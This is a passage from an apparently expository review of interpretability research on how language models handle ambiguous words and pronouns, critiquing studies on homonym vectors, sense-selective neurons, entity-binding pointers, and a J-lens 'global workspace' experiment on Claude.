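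Some of the sentences that Scott and colleagues used can't show a separation of senses. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the only word before "bank" is "The", so there is no context to indicate the sense when the model computes the vector there. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", everything up to "pen" is the same, so the two vectors at "pen" are identical in every layer. Both word pairs passed the checks for all three models. These examples contradict Scott and colleagues' statement that each word's vector already includes information from the context that settles its sense. In other examples, such as "The soup can is empty" and "I can help you tomorrow", the word's grammatical category changes along with its meaning.

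As a control, Scott and colleagues measured distances in Llama for unambiguous words that change position, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These distances were much smaller than those for homonyms, with medians of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, so a change of position doesn't explain the large distances for homonyms. But the control distances also rise and then fall, dropping about 15 percent in the late layers, compared with 12 percent for the homonyms. The late reconvergence may therefore be a general property of Llama's late layers that has little to do with ambiguity. A better control would put an unambiguous word such as "dentist" in two very different contexts.

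### Why predictions can diverge as the vectors converge

Vectors can move closer in direction while the predictions based on them move apart, because cosine distance depends on everything in the vectors and the prediction may depend mostly on a small part. Suppose each vector has two coordinates (all numbers here are invented). The first contains what the two uses of "bank" have in common, and the second distinguishes the financial sense from the river sense:

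| Layer | Financial "bank" | River "bank" | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.40 |
| Late | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.02 |

The second coordinates are twice as far apart in the late layer, but the shared part has grown tenfold, so the vectors point in almost the same direction. Suppose only "manager" or "erosion" can come next, and the model scores them by multiplying the second coordinate by 3 and −3 respectively. In the middle layer, "manager" has a probability of 0.95 after the financial "bank" and 0.05 after the river "bank". In the late layer, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002. The divergence between the two predictions rises from 2.7 to 6.0 (using natural logarithms), while the cosine distance falls almost to zero.

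Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but earlier studies that Scott and colleagues cite found that a few very large values can dominate the cosine. The Pythia results also suggest that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean less information. In the model with 410 million parameters, distances in the last layer best matched human judgements of how related two uses of a word are.

Scott and colleagues take the patching results as evidence that late-layer vectors still carry the sense and determine the output, but the late-layer results are less informative than they look. If the researchers read the prediction at the position they patched, swapping the vector after the last layer must transfer that prediction completely, because the output there depends only on that vector. Another problem is that one of their patching examples pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went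 to the bank for fishing". The vectors at "bank" are identical in these two sentences, so swapping them changes nothing, and any effect must come from a vector at a later word.

The middle-layer figures are more useful because copying a vector at those layers transferred most of the prediction, even though many layers of computation remained. The early-layer figures of 0.23 to 0.34 may reflect no transfer, since the two sentences could share up to 40 percent of their top tokens before patching. Other differences between the sentences, such as grammar or topic, may also contribute to the results, as in any patching experiment.

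Scott and colleagues also set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time and measured how much this reduced the differences between the two contexts in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the difference in both vectors and predictions, while zeroing a late layer removed only about 5 to 10 percent. In Llama, zeroing reduced the distance between vectors by 4 to 14 percent on average but the divergence between predictions by 95 to 100 percent, whichever layer they zeroed. They found no explanation for why Llama differed from Qwen, which has a similar design. Zeroing removes everything the vector contained, including which word it was, so the result can't identify the layers that determine the sense.

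### Neurons for words and neurons for senses

A model represents two uses of "bank" somewhat alike in every layer because they are the same word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of this similarity comes from the shared word. They examined neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 ambiguous words from text hand-labelled by sense.

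They compared four kinds of sentence pair, in which the word was the same or different and the sense was the same or different. In all nine models, the same word in two senses produced more similar activity than two words with the same sense. In the largest model, for example, the mean cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa then divided the excess due to the shared word by the full range between the most and least similar kinds of pair:

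(same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers. Deeper layers therefore depend less on the word's form, though they still depend on it to some extent.

Ait Hou and Hwa next looked for neurons whose activity differs strongly between two senses of a word. Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's neurons met their criterion. A probe identified the sense 91 percent of the time from these sense-selective neurons alone, and 42 percent of the time from "sense-blind" neurons, whose activity hardly differs between the senses. With either group, a probe identified the word itself about 85 percent of the time. The gap in sense accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the neurons for this property. With a random group of neurons, sense accuracy was 69 percent,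 so information about the sense isn't confined to the few most selective ones.

Removing neurons gives better evidence that the groups do different work. The figures below are changes in GPT-2's perplexity, which rises when the model predicts text less well:

| Neurons removed | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
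| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, but the result for sense A is weaker because removing random neurons changed the perplexity by a similar amount in the other direction.

If the vector at "bank" in a sentence about rivers resembles the vector for a financial bank, the model may still be representing the losing financial sense, or the resemblance may come from the word alone. Sparse autoencoders don't remove this problem. In the two models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, between 18 and 36 percent of the active features did not distinguish a word's senses, and in GPT-2 a dictionary four times as large did no better. One feature was active for 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". A feature for "bank" that is active in both river and financial contexts is therefore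 poor evidence that both senses are present.

### Separation and coexistence

Suppose the distance between the vectors for the financial "bank" and the river "bank" grows from zero at the input to 0.5 in the middle layers. The distances would be the same whether both vectors started with signals for both senses and each lost one, or started with neither and each gained one.

Newer methods of reading senses have the same limitation when the context is already clear. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) used models that process text and generate images, and had each model draw a picture from its own vector for a word. Their sentences used a word twice in different senses, such as a whiskered seal and a wax seal. On average, the models drew both senses correctly for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words, far above chance. This shows that the vectors had separated, but the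 context had settled each sense before the word appeared.

Testing whether both senses coexist also requires a neutral sentence, such as "She walked to the bank". Researchers could compare its vector at "bank" with those in "She got a loan from the bank" and "She caught a trout from the bank". If the model represents both senses, the neutral vector should contain a signal for each. The researchers could then continue the neutral sentence with "to open an account" or "to catch a trout". The continuation wouldn't change the vector at "bank", so they would have to look for the chosen sense at the later words. Finally, they could remove the signal for one sense at "bank" and check whether the model does worse on the continuation that needs that sense.

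### A vector midway between two senses

Even in a neutral sentence, the position of the word's vector may not show how the model interprets the word. Suppose that in some layer the financial "bank" has the vector (1, 0) and the river "bank" has (0, 1), and that researchers find (0.5, 0.5) for neutral sentences.

This point may only be an average over sentences, half of them at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1).

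If a single sentence has the vector (0.5, 0.5), it may be a blend, with both senses present at half strength. But the same vector can also be an undecided state that contains neither. The two clear vectors can be written as

(1, 0) = 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1)

(0, 1) = 0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1)

In this description, (1, 1) represents what the two senses share, perhaps only the word "bank" and the fact that it is a noun. The direction (1, −1) distinguishes the senses. The neutral vector is 0.5 × (1, 1), so it contains the shared part and favours neither sense.

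Both descriptions of the vector are mathematically correct, so the answer depends on how later layers use it. Suppose one later neuron responds to the first coordinate and leads to predictions about money, while another responds to the second and leads to predictions about water. If each neuron becomes active above 0.3, the neutral vector activates both and the model treats it as a blend, but if each needs at least 0.7, the vector activates neither. Two separate detectors would help only if they ignored the part of the vector that both senses share. Researchers could train them on other words with the same meanings, such as "lender" and "shore", so that they don't respond to the word "bank".

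Both possibilities have counterparts in older theories of meaning. *Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2004 neural network model of word recognition that starts in a blend of a homonym's unrelated meanings and gradually settles into one. The time it takes to settle would explain why people recognise homonyms more slowly than unambiguous words. *Open System Categorical Quantum Semantics in Natural Language Processing* (2015) represents a homonym without context as a set of meanings with probabilities, which keeps the meanings distinct in a way that a single averaged vector may not. It treats a word like "bank", used for both the institution and its building, as one broader concept.

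### Experiments with neutral contexts

An early study, *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), compared BERT's vector for "bank" in "She sees the bank" with its vectors for "treasury", "ATM", "shore" and "beach" when each replaced "bank". Using different words keeps a shared word form from affecting the comparison. In a similar test, "lead" in "She has the lead" was slightly closer to words for an advantage than to words for the metal. Closeness to one sense doesn't show whether the other is also present.

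When the context gives no clue, models seem to favour the sense that is more common in their training text. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports this for "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation, as in "You may leave", or likelihood, as in "It may rain". The models' preferences matched the estimated frequencies of these senses only when the context didn't settle which was meant. A model could show this preference because it represents both senses in each sentence and gives the common one more weight, or because it picks one sense each time and picks the common one more often.

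White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, compared vectors for the word "bat" in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They used neutral prompts such as "a bat in a box" and clear ones such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". From the differences between the vectors, they calculated a direction for each sense. Moving the neutral vector in one of these directions made that kind of bat appear more often in the images. They concluded that the encoder represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses.

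One of their measurements doesn't fit that conclusion well. They constructed each direction so that its own sense would have a positive value on it and the other sense would be near zero. A blend should therefore have positive values on both. But neutral prompts usually had negative values on both, and only occasionally positive ones. In the two-dimensional example, this would be a point such as (−0.2, −0.2), which isn't between the senses and looks more like an undecided state. However, the method may have favoured negative values, because the researchers built the directions from the differences between clear and neutral prompts.

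White and Cotterell also averaged the vectors for two different prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and gave the result to the image generator. For the pairs they report, 41.5 percent of the images showed both things, and most of the rest showed only one. A later network can therefore recover two separate meanings from a single combined vector. However, they had selected pairs for which this worked, and "cat" plus "dog" produced a hybrid animal. Ordinary ambiguous prompts seldom produce both senses. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), two or more senses appeared in 16.5 percent of cases for "row" and 12.8 percent for "pot", but never for "plant". A language model has to choose one next token even when its vector contains two senses, so its text would rarely reveal a blend as an image can.

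### Artificial homonyms

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, come closest to running the missing test in language models. They created ambiguous words so that they could control which senses each word had. In a collection of recipes, for instance, they replaced half the occurrences of both "structure" and "marmalade" with an invented word, "structalade". They also invented general terms by merging similar words, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya". They trained small six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories that contained 50 invented words, all of one kind.

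They then compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with a version that ended in "like the other marmalade". After each layer, they took the vector at the end of each sentence and measured its similarity to the vector for "This is another marmalade, like the other one". If naming marmalade settles the sense of "structalade", the similarity should be higher for the second sentence. They did the same for "structure" and averaged the two increases.

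The similarity rose in the middle layers for the artificial homonyms but hardly changed in any layer for the general terms. Regneri and colleagues conclude that the models resolve a homonym to one sense but leave a general term unspecified. This would suit text prediction, since a recipe may continue in much the same way whether a "papango" is a mango or a papaya. In neutral sentences, the vectors for homonyms were closer to the more frequent of the two original words, in line with the results for "may" and "must".

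However, the clear sentence contains the word "marmalade", which could make its final vector more similar to that of another sentence about marmalade even if the model's interpretation of "structalade" did not change. This effect would be small for "papango", because sentences about different tropical fruits already resemble each other. Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may hide a change in the general terms. Replacing "structalade" with an unrelated noun, as in "This is another spoon, like the other marmalade", would show how much of the rise comes from the added word. It would not show whether both senses were present at "structalade" beforehand.

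## What happens when a pronoun has two possible referents?

In "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", both candidates for "she" are already in the text. This makes reference different from parsing and word sense, where a model has to construct the candidates itself, such as the two parses of "signed the bill" or the two senses of "bank". The vectors at the positions of "Abby" and "Brittney" stay the same when the model reaches "she", and attention at "she" and every later word can reach both. A model could therefore keep both referents open by not choosing between them. To show that it holds two readings, researchers need evidence that it has linked the pronoun to each woman, because it can access both names even if it hasn't made those links.

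### How models look up an entity

Research on entity binding, or how a model tracks which things in a text belong together, suggests what such a link might consist of. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect "pie" with Ann. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use three kinds of pointer for this. A positional pointer gives the answer's position (the second clause), a lexical pointer gives the word paired with the answer ("pie"), and a reflexive pointer leads directly to the answer ("Ann").

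The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers normally lead to the same entity. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of prompts that arranged the same names, foods and drinks differently. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the other, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. When the researchers copied the vector at the last word of the second prompt into the first, the vector's positional pointer led to jam, its lexical pointer to ale and its reflexive pointer to pie.

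In tests with lists of 20 clauses, each pointer raised the score of its own candidate. Pointers to clauses far apart hardly affected one another, while pointers to clauses close together could strengthen or weaken each other. A formula that adds the three contributions matched the probabilities of Gemma-2-2b with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for a formula that used only an exact position. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

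A single vector can therefore point to several entities, which can compete until the output. But the researchers created this competition by transplanting a vector, and their questions had clear answers, so we don't know from this whether an ambiguous pronoun produces competing pointers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also copied a pointer to "cod" into a prompt that didn't mention cod. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word. So the vector at "she" might point to both Abby and Brittney without containing either name, in which case a probe that looks for the names there would miss both links.

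A probe for the order of the entities might work better. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) could tell from Llama-3-8B's vectors whether an attribute belonged to the first entity in a text, the second or a later one. Such a probe could still mislead when a pronoun is ambiguous. If a linear probe reads the entity's number on a single scale, a vector halfway between those for the first and third entities will look like a pointer to the second.

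### Which candidate does the pronoun resemble?

Most English speakers who read "Sally frightened Mary because she" take "she" to be Sally. If the verb is "feared", they take "she" to be Mary. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2020) tested whether models have similar preferences, using 246 verbs for which an earlier study had measured human preferences. When the two people differed in gender, GPT-2 XL matched the human pattern, assigning lower surprisal to the pronoun for the person the verb favours.

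When both candidates have the same gender, the surprisal of "she" can't show which one the model prefers. For these sentences, Davis and van Schijndel compared the pronoun's vector with each candidate's, layer by layer. In GPT-2 XL, the pronoun's vector was slightly more similar to the subject's after verbs that favour the subject, from layer 15 to layer 47, but the verb had no effect on its similarity to the object's. TransformerXL showed a small effect only for the object. They conclude that the verb has a weak influence when both candidates fit.

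The effect for the subject is easier to interpret than one for the object would be, because the subject comes before the verb. The vector at "mother" is the same in "The mother amused the girl because she" and "The mother applauded the girl because she", so any change in similarity must come from the vector at "she". But the effect is evidence only of a preference for one candidate, and doesn't show whether the model also links "she" to the other. The effect may also be small because similarity is a poor measure of reference. If the link is a pointer, the vector at "she" doesn't need to resemble the one at "mother".

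In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) come closer to measuring both candidates inside a current model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which can continue with "them" or "her", and studied the ones for which it predicted "them". Only the attention part of layer 23 directly affected this prediction. At the last word, one of the two most important attention heads in that layer gave most of its weight to "Mary" and "sister". When the prompt had "her bike" instead of "her sister", the weight went to "Mary". Replacing the information these heads read at "sister" with the information at "bike" made "them" much less likely.

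Attention to two people isn't evidence of two readings here, because "them" refers to both, and the heads may be collecting the members of a single referent. The prompts do contain an ambiguity, since "her" could mean Mary or her sister, but the study didn't separate those readings. The model also had to choose a pronoun, whereas a reader of "she" has to work out who it refers to.

### Recognising that a pronoun is ambiguous

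Recognising an ambiguity is different from representing both readings, and most tests of ambiguous pronouns measure only recognition.

Yuan and colleagues wrote an early set of matched sentences, including the pair with "upset" and "hugged", and used it to test five coreference systems, programs that group the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Unlike people, four of the systems made almost the same decisions for both versions. Only 0.6 to 4 percent of their output would have had to change for the two sets of decisions to match. For the fifth system, based on the language model SpanBERT, the figure was 11.7 percent, and the changes often just linked the pronoun to the other person. The researchers compared only final decisions, so their results can't distinguish a system that narrowly favored Abby from one that gave Brittney no weight.

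Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-Detect*, gave 1,930 of these sentences to newer models. The table shows some of their results:

| Who answered, and how | Correct person in clear sentences (%) | Ambiguity detected in ambiguous sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o, with the option to answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9 | 83.4 |
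| o3, with the option to answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the context resolves "the ambiguity here" | 5.2 | 99.6 |

Shore and colleagues conclude that these models can resolve clear pronouns or detect ambiguous ones, but can't do both at once. Their scoring makes the gap between models and people look larger than it is. People could answer "probably Abby", which counted as correct in a clear sentence and as detecting the ambiguity in an ambiguous one. Models given the option to answer "Ambiguous" had to choose between that and a name. If people's answers count as correct only when they are confident, their score on clear sentences falls to 50.9 percent, not far above GPT-4o's 41.9.

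With that prompt, GPT-4o also distinguished the two kinds of sentence to some extent, detecting 83 percent of the ambiguous ones and calling at most 58 percent of the clear ones ambiguous. Much of the trade-off probably comes from how strongly each prompt encourages the answer "ambiguous". The last prompt in the table even presupposes an ambiguity.

The wording of the question mattered just as much in Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* They used 44 sentences such as "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", in which "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train that they now form. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave very different answers to four questions:

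- **Is "it" ambiguous?** Both models answered yes every time.
- **What are all the possible referents?** Aya-Expanse-8B consistently named just one of the two parts. Qwen2.5-7B named both in half of the cases. They rarely mentioned the train.
- **Which of these is the referent?** The options included "any of the above objects", which the models almost never chose.
- **Can "it" be the train?** Both answered yes about 60 percent of the time, but Aya did so almost as often when the engineer had detached the engine.

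The perfect score on the first question may reflect a shortcut. The unambiguous sentences in that test, such as "The Michelin chef prepared the dish and served it", contain only one object that "it" could refer to. A model could do well by answering "ambiguous" whenever a sentence mentions two objects. That shortcut doesn't work on the sentences by Yuan and colleagues, because both versions mention the same number of people.

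These questions also come after the sentence, so the model may work out the possible referents only when asked. An answer of "ambiguous" therefore doesn't show that it linked the pronoun to two things while reading. A model that names one referent may also still represent another. When the sentence ended in "sent the" instead of "sent it", Qwen gave the word for the joined object ("train") an average probability of 0.19, and the likelier of the two parts 0.06. After "detached", the joined object got 0.05 and the likelier part 0.21. The joined object therefore affected Qwen's predictions, although Qwen rarely listed it as a referent.

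A model's choice of referent can also change while the sentence stays the same. In *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first gave InstructGPT stories in which the pronoun always referred to someone other than the subject. InstructGPT then chose the subject less often in ambiguous stories, as people do. The model must have had both referents available, but it could still have settled on one each time it read a story.

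### The brain's response to ambiguous reference

Recordings of brain activity also don't easily distinguish holding two referents in mind from noticing an ambiguity. For *Individual differences and contextual bias in pronoun resolution* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 students reading Dutch sentences like "Jennifer Lopez told Madonna that she had too much money". The ambiguous pronoun produced a negative shift over the front of the head, relative to the pronoun in sentences about a man and a woman, from about 400 to 1,500 milliseconds after it appeared.

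The shift was larger in people who did better on a test of memory for words they had just read, and the lower-scoring half of the group didn't show it. It also shrank as the context favoured one person more strongly. Nieuwland and Van Berkum think many readers adopt the most plausible referent and never notice the ambiguity. Some participants in *Individual differences in the processing of referential dependencies* (2018) showed a positive shift instead.

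*The Neurocognition of Referential Ambiguity in Language Comprehension* (Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2008) reviews a related experiment with stories about two nephews at a family gathering. The words "the nephew" produced the negative shift, but not if one of the nephews had already left. The response therefore depends on who is still a plausible referent, not just on how many nephews the story has mentioned. The same stories would make a good test for language models, because attention can still reach the nephew who left. If a supposed signal of two referents remains after he leaves, it probably reflects only that the text mentioned him.

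The shift continued after the story had made clear which nephew was meant, and it didn't change immediately at the disambiguating word. We therefore can't use its duration to measure how long people keep both referents in mind. Nieuwland and Van Berkum consider several explanations for the shift, including that people search their memory for more clues, inhibit one candidate or merely notice the ambiguity.

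Other experiments test more directly what happens to the rejected referent. People read sentences such as "Jim predicted that Pam would lose the race but she came in first" and judged whether a given name had appeared. They recognised "Pam" more easily after the pronoun than before it, and "Jim" less easily. In a 1990 study by MacDonald and MacWhinney, these effects came much later when the pronoun was ambiguous. Critics say the task encourages strategies that people don't use in normal reading.

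### Following the losing referent

No published study appears to have tracked a pronoun's rejected referent inside a language model after a later word resolves the ambiguity. A minimal study could start with "Anna told Susan that she had won and". If the next words are "congratulated her", "she" almost certainly refers to Susan, and if they are "thanked her for her support", it probably refers to Anna.

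Researchers could train one detector for pronouns that refer to the first person mentioned and another for pronouns that refer to the second. The training examples would be sentences in which gender makes the referent clear, such as "Anna told David that she had won" and "David told Anna that she had won". Researchers could then check whether both detectors respond to the ambiguous "she".

After "thanked", the detector for the second person would show whether a link to Susan remains. Because her name is still in the text, the researchers would need to compare her with someone "she" could not refer to, such as David in "Anna told David that she had won and thanked him for his support". If the detector responds no more strongly to Susan than to David, there is no sign that the model still treats her as a possible winner. If it responds more strongly to Susan, the researchers could remove that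 signal and check whether the model changes its answer about who won.

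## Does one reading win abruptly at a certain depth?

If two readings compete in the way workspace theory suggests, one should become strong and the other weak within a few layers, even when the evidence for them is almost balanced. The studies of parses and word senses show no clear sign of this. Hanna and Mueller's probe gave both parses moderate probability in nearly all layers of Pythia-70m, and most studies of word senses used contexts that already settled which sense was meant.

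An experiment at Anthropic, published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came closer to a direct test. Wes Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 inputs that lay between two country names, and in later layers one name usually won. This is good evidence that a language model can turn a balanced input into a one-sided representation, but much weaker evidence that models choose between two readings of a sentence in the same way.

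### Reading words off an activation

The experiment relies partly on a new method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens). The older logit lens, which Scott and colleagues used on ambiguous words, works badly in early layers because those layers represent information in a different format from the final layer. The J-lens translates a vector into the final layer's format before applying the output matrix.

To find the translation, researchers measure the effects of small changes. If one number in a middle-layer vector rises slightly, the numbers in the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones shift a little too. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. Let h be the vector, ℓ the layer, t the position of the change and t′ a position where its effect appears. The lens for layer ℓ is then

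J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts. In any single text, the rates of change depend on what the model is doing there. For example, a signal for France might favour "Paris" in a question about capitals and "French" in one about languages. The average keeps what many contexts have in common, which is roughly a disposition to mention France at some point.

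Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. Each token also has its own direction in every layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space contains all the vectors made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations.

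The J-space is a small part of Claude's representation, but it has a large influence on what Claude reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5 percent when they swapped only the rest, which carries about 93 percent of the variance. They therefore consider the J-space a candidate for a workspace.

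Layer numbers are percentages of depth, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through the network. Before about layer 38, the J-lens gives mostly meaningless words, and after about layer 92, it mostly gives the next word of the text. The researchers therefore treat the layers between these points as the workspace.

### A mixture of two countries

In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

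mixed vector = (1 − α) × (vector for B) + α × (vector for A)

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In each case they moved α from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A) and recorded the vector at that position in every sampled layer.

They then compared each recorded vector with the ones that the two pure names produce in the same sentence and layer. On a line from the B vector to the A vector, the mixed vector's position is

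share = (h_mixed − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

A share of 0 means the vector is level with B, and a share of 1 means it is level with A. This measure doesn't use the J-lens, so faults in the lens can't affect it.

In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1. The switch was about equally sharp in all later layers. The researchers saw much the same pattern when they looked only at the part of the vector along the two countries' J-lens directions.

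With a pure name, the country appeared among the J-lens's top words after a few layers, but with an evenly balanced mixture, neither country appeared there until about layer 38.

The lens may be partly responsible for this delay. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the J-lens as a linear approximation to everything the network does after a given layer. The averaged Jacobian would be the best such approximation if activations followed a normal distribution, but they don't, and the rest of the network isn't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the resulting errors were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. An early layer may therefore contain a name that the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether the J-space is empty in early layers or only looks empty through the lens.

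### How sudden is the change?

A network can develop an abrupt switch between readings gradually, over many layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far α has to move for the share to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. This width would be 0.8 if the share equalled α, and zero for a perfect switch. It fell steeply from about layer 21 to about layer 42, a fifth of the network's depth. By layer 42, a small change in α could flip the representation from one country to the other. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, so they could not have located a sudden change more precisely than that.

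The switch was slightly sharper in the J-space than in the rest of the vector, and the J-space reached its sharpest point earlier. The researchers chose the most balanced value of α for each pair of countries and looked at the 40 sentences individually. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, most of the J-space shares were near 0 or 1, while many shares for the rest of the vector were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, the shares for both parts had split into two groups, more clearly in the J-space.

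For a time, then, the J-space had usually settled on one country while the rest of the vector often had not. This resembles a workspace that selects one reading and then passes it on, but the experiment doesn't show that the J-space caused the rest of the vector to settle. A common influence, such as the same attention heads writing to both parts, could have produced the same order. To distinguish these explanations, one could hold the J-space part at its balanced value and check whether the rest still settles.

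The two groups also mean something different here than in experiments on people, where they come from repeating one stimulus. Claude's two groups consist of different sentences and appear because the threshold varies between sentences.

Suppose, for example, that the share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a width of 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.4 in one sentence and 0.6 in another. At α = 0.5, the shares are 0.99 and 0.01. If the width is 0.8 instead, they are 0.63 and 0.37. Any sharp enough switch will split the sentences into two groups if its threshold varies enough between them. The split largely follows from the sharpness, so it isn't strong additional evidence for ignition. It does rule out that the balanced inputs left Claude equally undecided in every sentence.

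### Sharp switching without a workspace

A network that merely weighs evidence could also switch sharply, because α is a mixing proportion and not a probability. Imagine an observer who knows that the input started as one of the two names and that random noise then moved it. Let d be the distance between the names' vectors and s the typical size of the noise in any one direction. For normally distributed noise, the logarithm of the odds in favour of country A is

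log odds = (d² / s²) × (α − 1/2)

If d is five times s, the observer assigns a probability of 0.08 that a mixture with α = 0.4 is A, and 0.92 that a mixture with α = 0.6 is A. If d is ten times s, the probability at α = 0.4 falls to about 1 in 22,000. The observer's conclusion flips as α passes one half, even though the observer has no workspace or internal competition.

In ordinary use, Claude never receives a mixture of two country names' vectors, so it has had no reason to learn that a vector that is 40 percent one name should count as a 40 percent chance of that name. It could sensibly treat the mixture as a slightly damaged version of the nearer name. The word "bank", by contrast, is an ordinary input, and both of its senses may be reasonable given the words so far. A model that always resolves a mixed vector to the nearer name might still keep both senses of "bank" in proportion to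 their probabilities, because accurate prediction requires it.

Sharp switches can also develop from small steps. Suppose each of several layers doubles the logarithm of the odds for whichever country is ahead. A share of 0.40 for country A then becomes 0.31 after one layer, 0.16 after two and 0.04 after three, while a share of 0.60 moves just as far in the other direction. Every layer does the same thing, but the result after the third looks almost all-or-none. This would fit the gradual narrowing between layers 21 and 42. Some workspace theorists might still call it ignition, even though it would not occur at any single depth, because ignition in the brain is thought to work by repeated amplification and Dehaene and Naccache allow layers to stand in for time.

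Sharp boundaries may also be common in trained networks, whether or not the inputs are rivals. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study in which Janiak and colleagues moved inputs gradually from one point to another. Middle-layer representations stayed stable over a stretch and then changed sharply at a boundary. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel between these stable regions and ignition. But if such boundaries separate inputs of every kind, the switch between countries may be weak evidence of how a model chooses between interpretations.

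As a control, the researchers could mix "France" with a word that makes no sense in the sentence, such as "seven". If the switch is as sharp as it is between two countries, it probably reflects how the network separates tokens in general. If the switch between countries is much sharper, competition between plausible candidates becomes a better explanation, since both countries make sense in the gap. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the sharpness comes from the architecture alone.

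### Room for more than one idea

One country might also keep the other out of the J-space because the J-space has limited capacity. To measure this capacity, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 comma-separated words. At each comma, they counted a listed word as present if it was among the J-lens's top 25 words in any workspace layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words Claude had already read were present in the J-space at once. That number stayed the same as the list grew because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present in a single layer, so different layers can hold different words, and the J-space as a whole can hold more than any one layer.

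Lists of related words behaved differently. When Claude read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present in the J-space after the first few, including those it had not yet read. After "shark" alone, the top words already included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". The researchers think the J-space was representing the category through its members, not storing each word separately.

When the list changed category, the old category disappeared quickly. After eight animals and a single colour, colour words dominated and most of the animals were gone. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, every category appeared at the start of its block and vanished within a few words of the next block starting. Words could stay present for a long time within a block, so the new category removed them, not the passing of time.

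The colours seem to displace the animals, but the measure exaggerates the effect. Only 25 words fit in the top 25, so if dozens of colour words become active, the animals will drop out even if their own signals are as strong as before. The main results held with other cut-offs, but those also depend on how words rank against each other. Keeping the animals active was also of little use once the list had moved on to colours. A list that might return to animals at any moment would test whether Claude can keep both categories active when both are useful.

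In another experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both could appear at the same token. If one topic was among the top ten words, the other was too 46 percent of the time, close to the 53 percent expected if the topics didn't affect each other. When Claude instead had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two shared a token only 9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 29 percent. The answer to the calculation reached the top five words somewhere in the response in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when Claude had only the calculation to think about.

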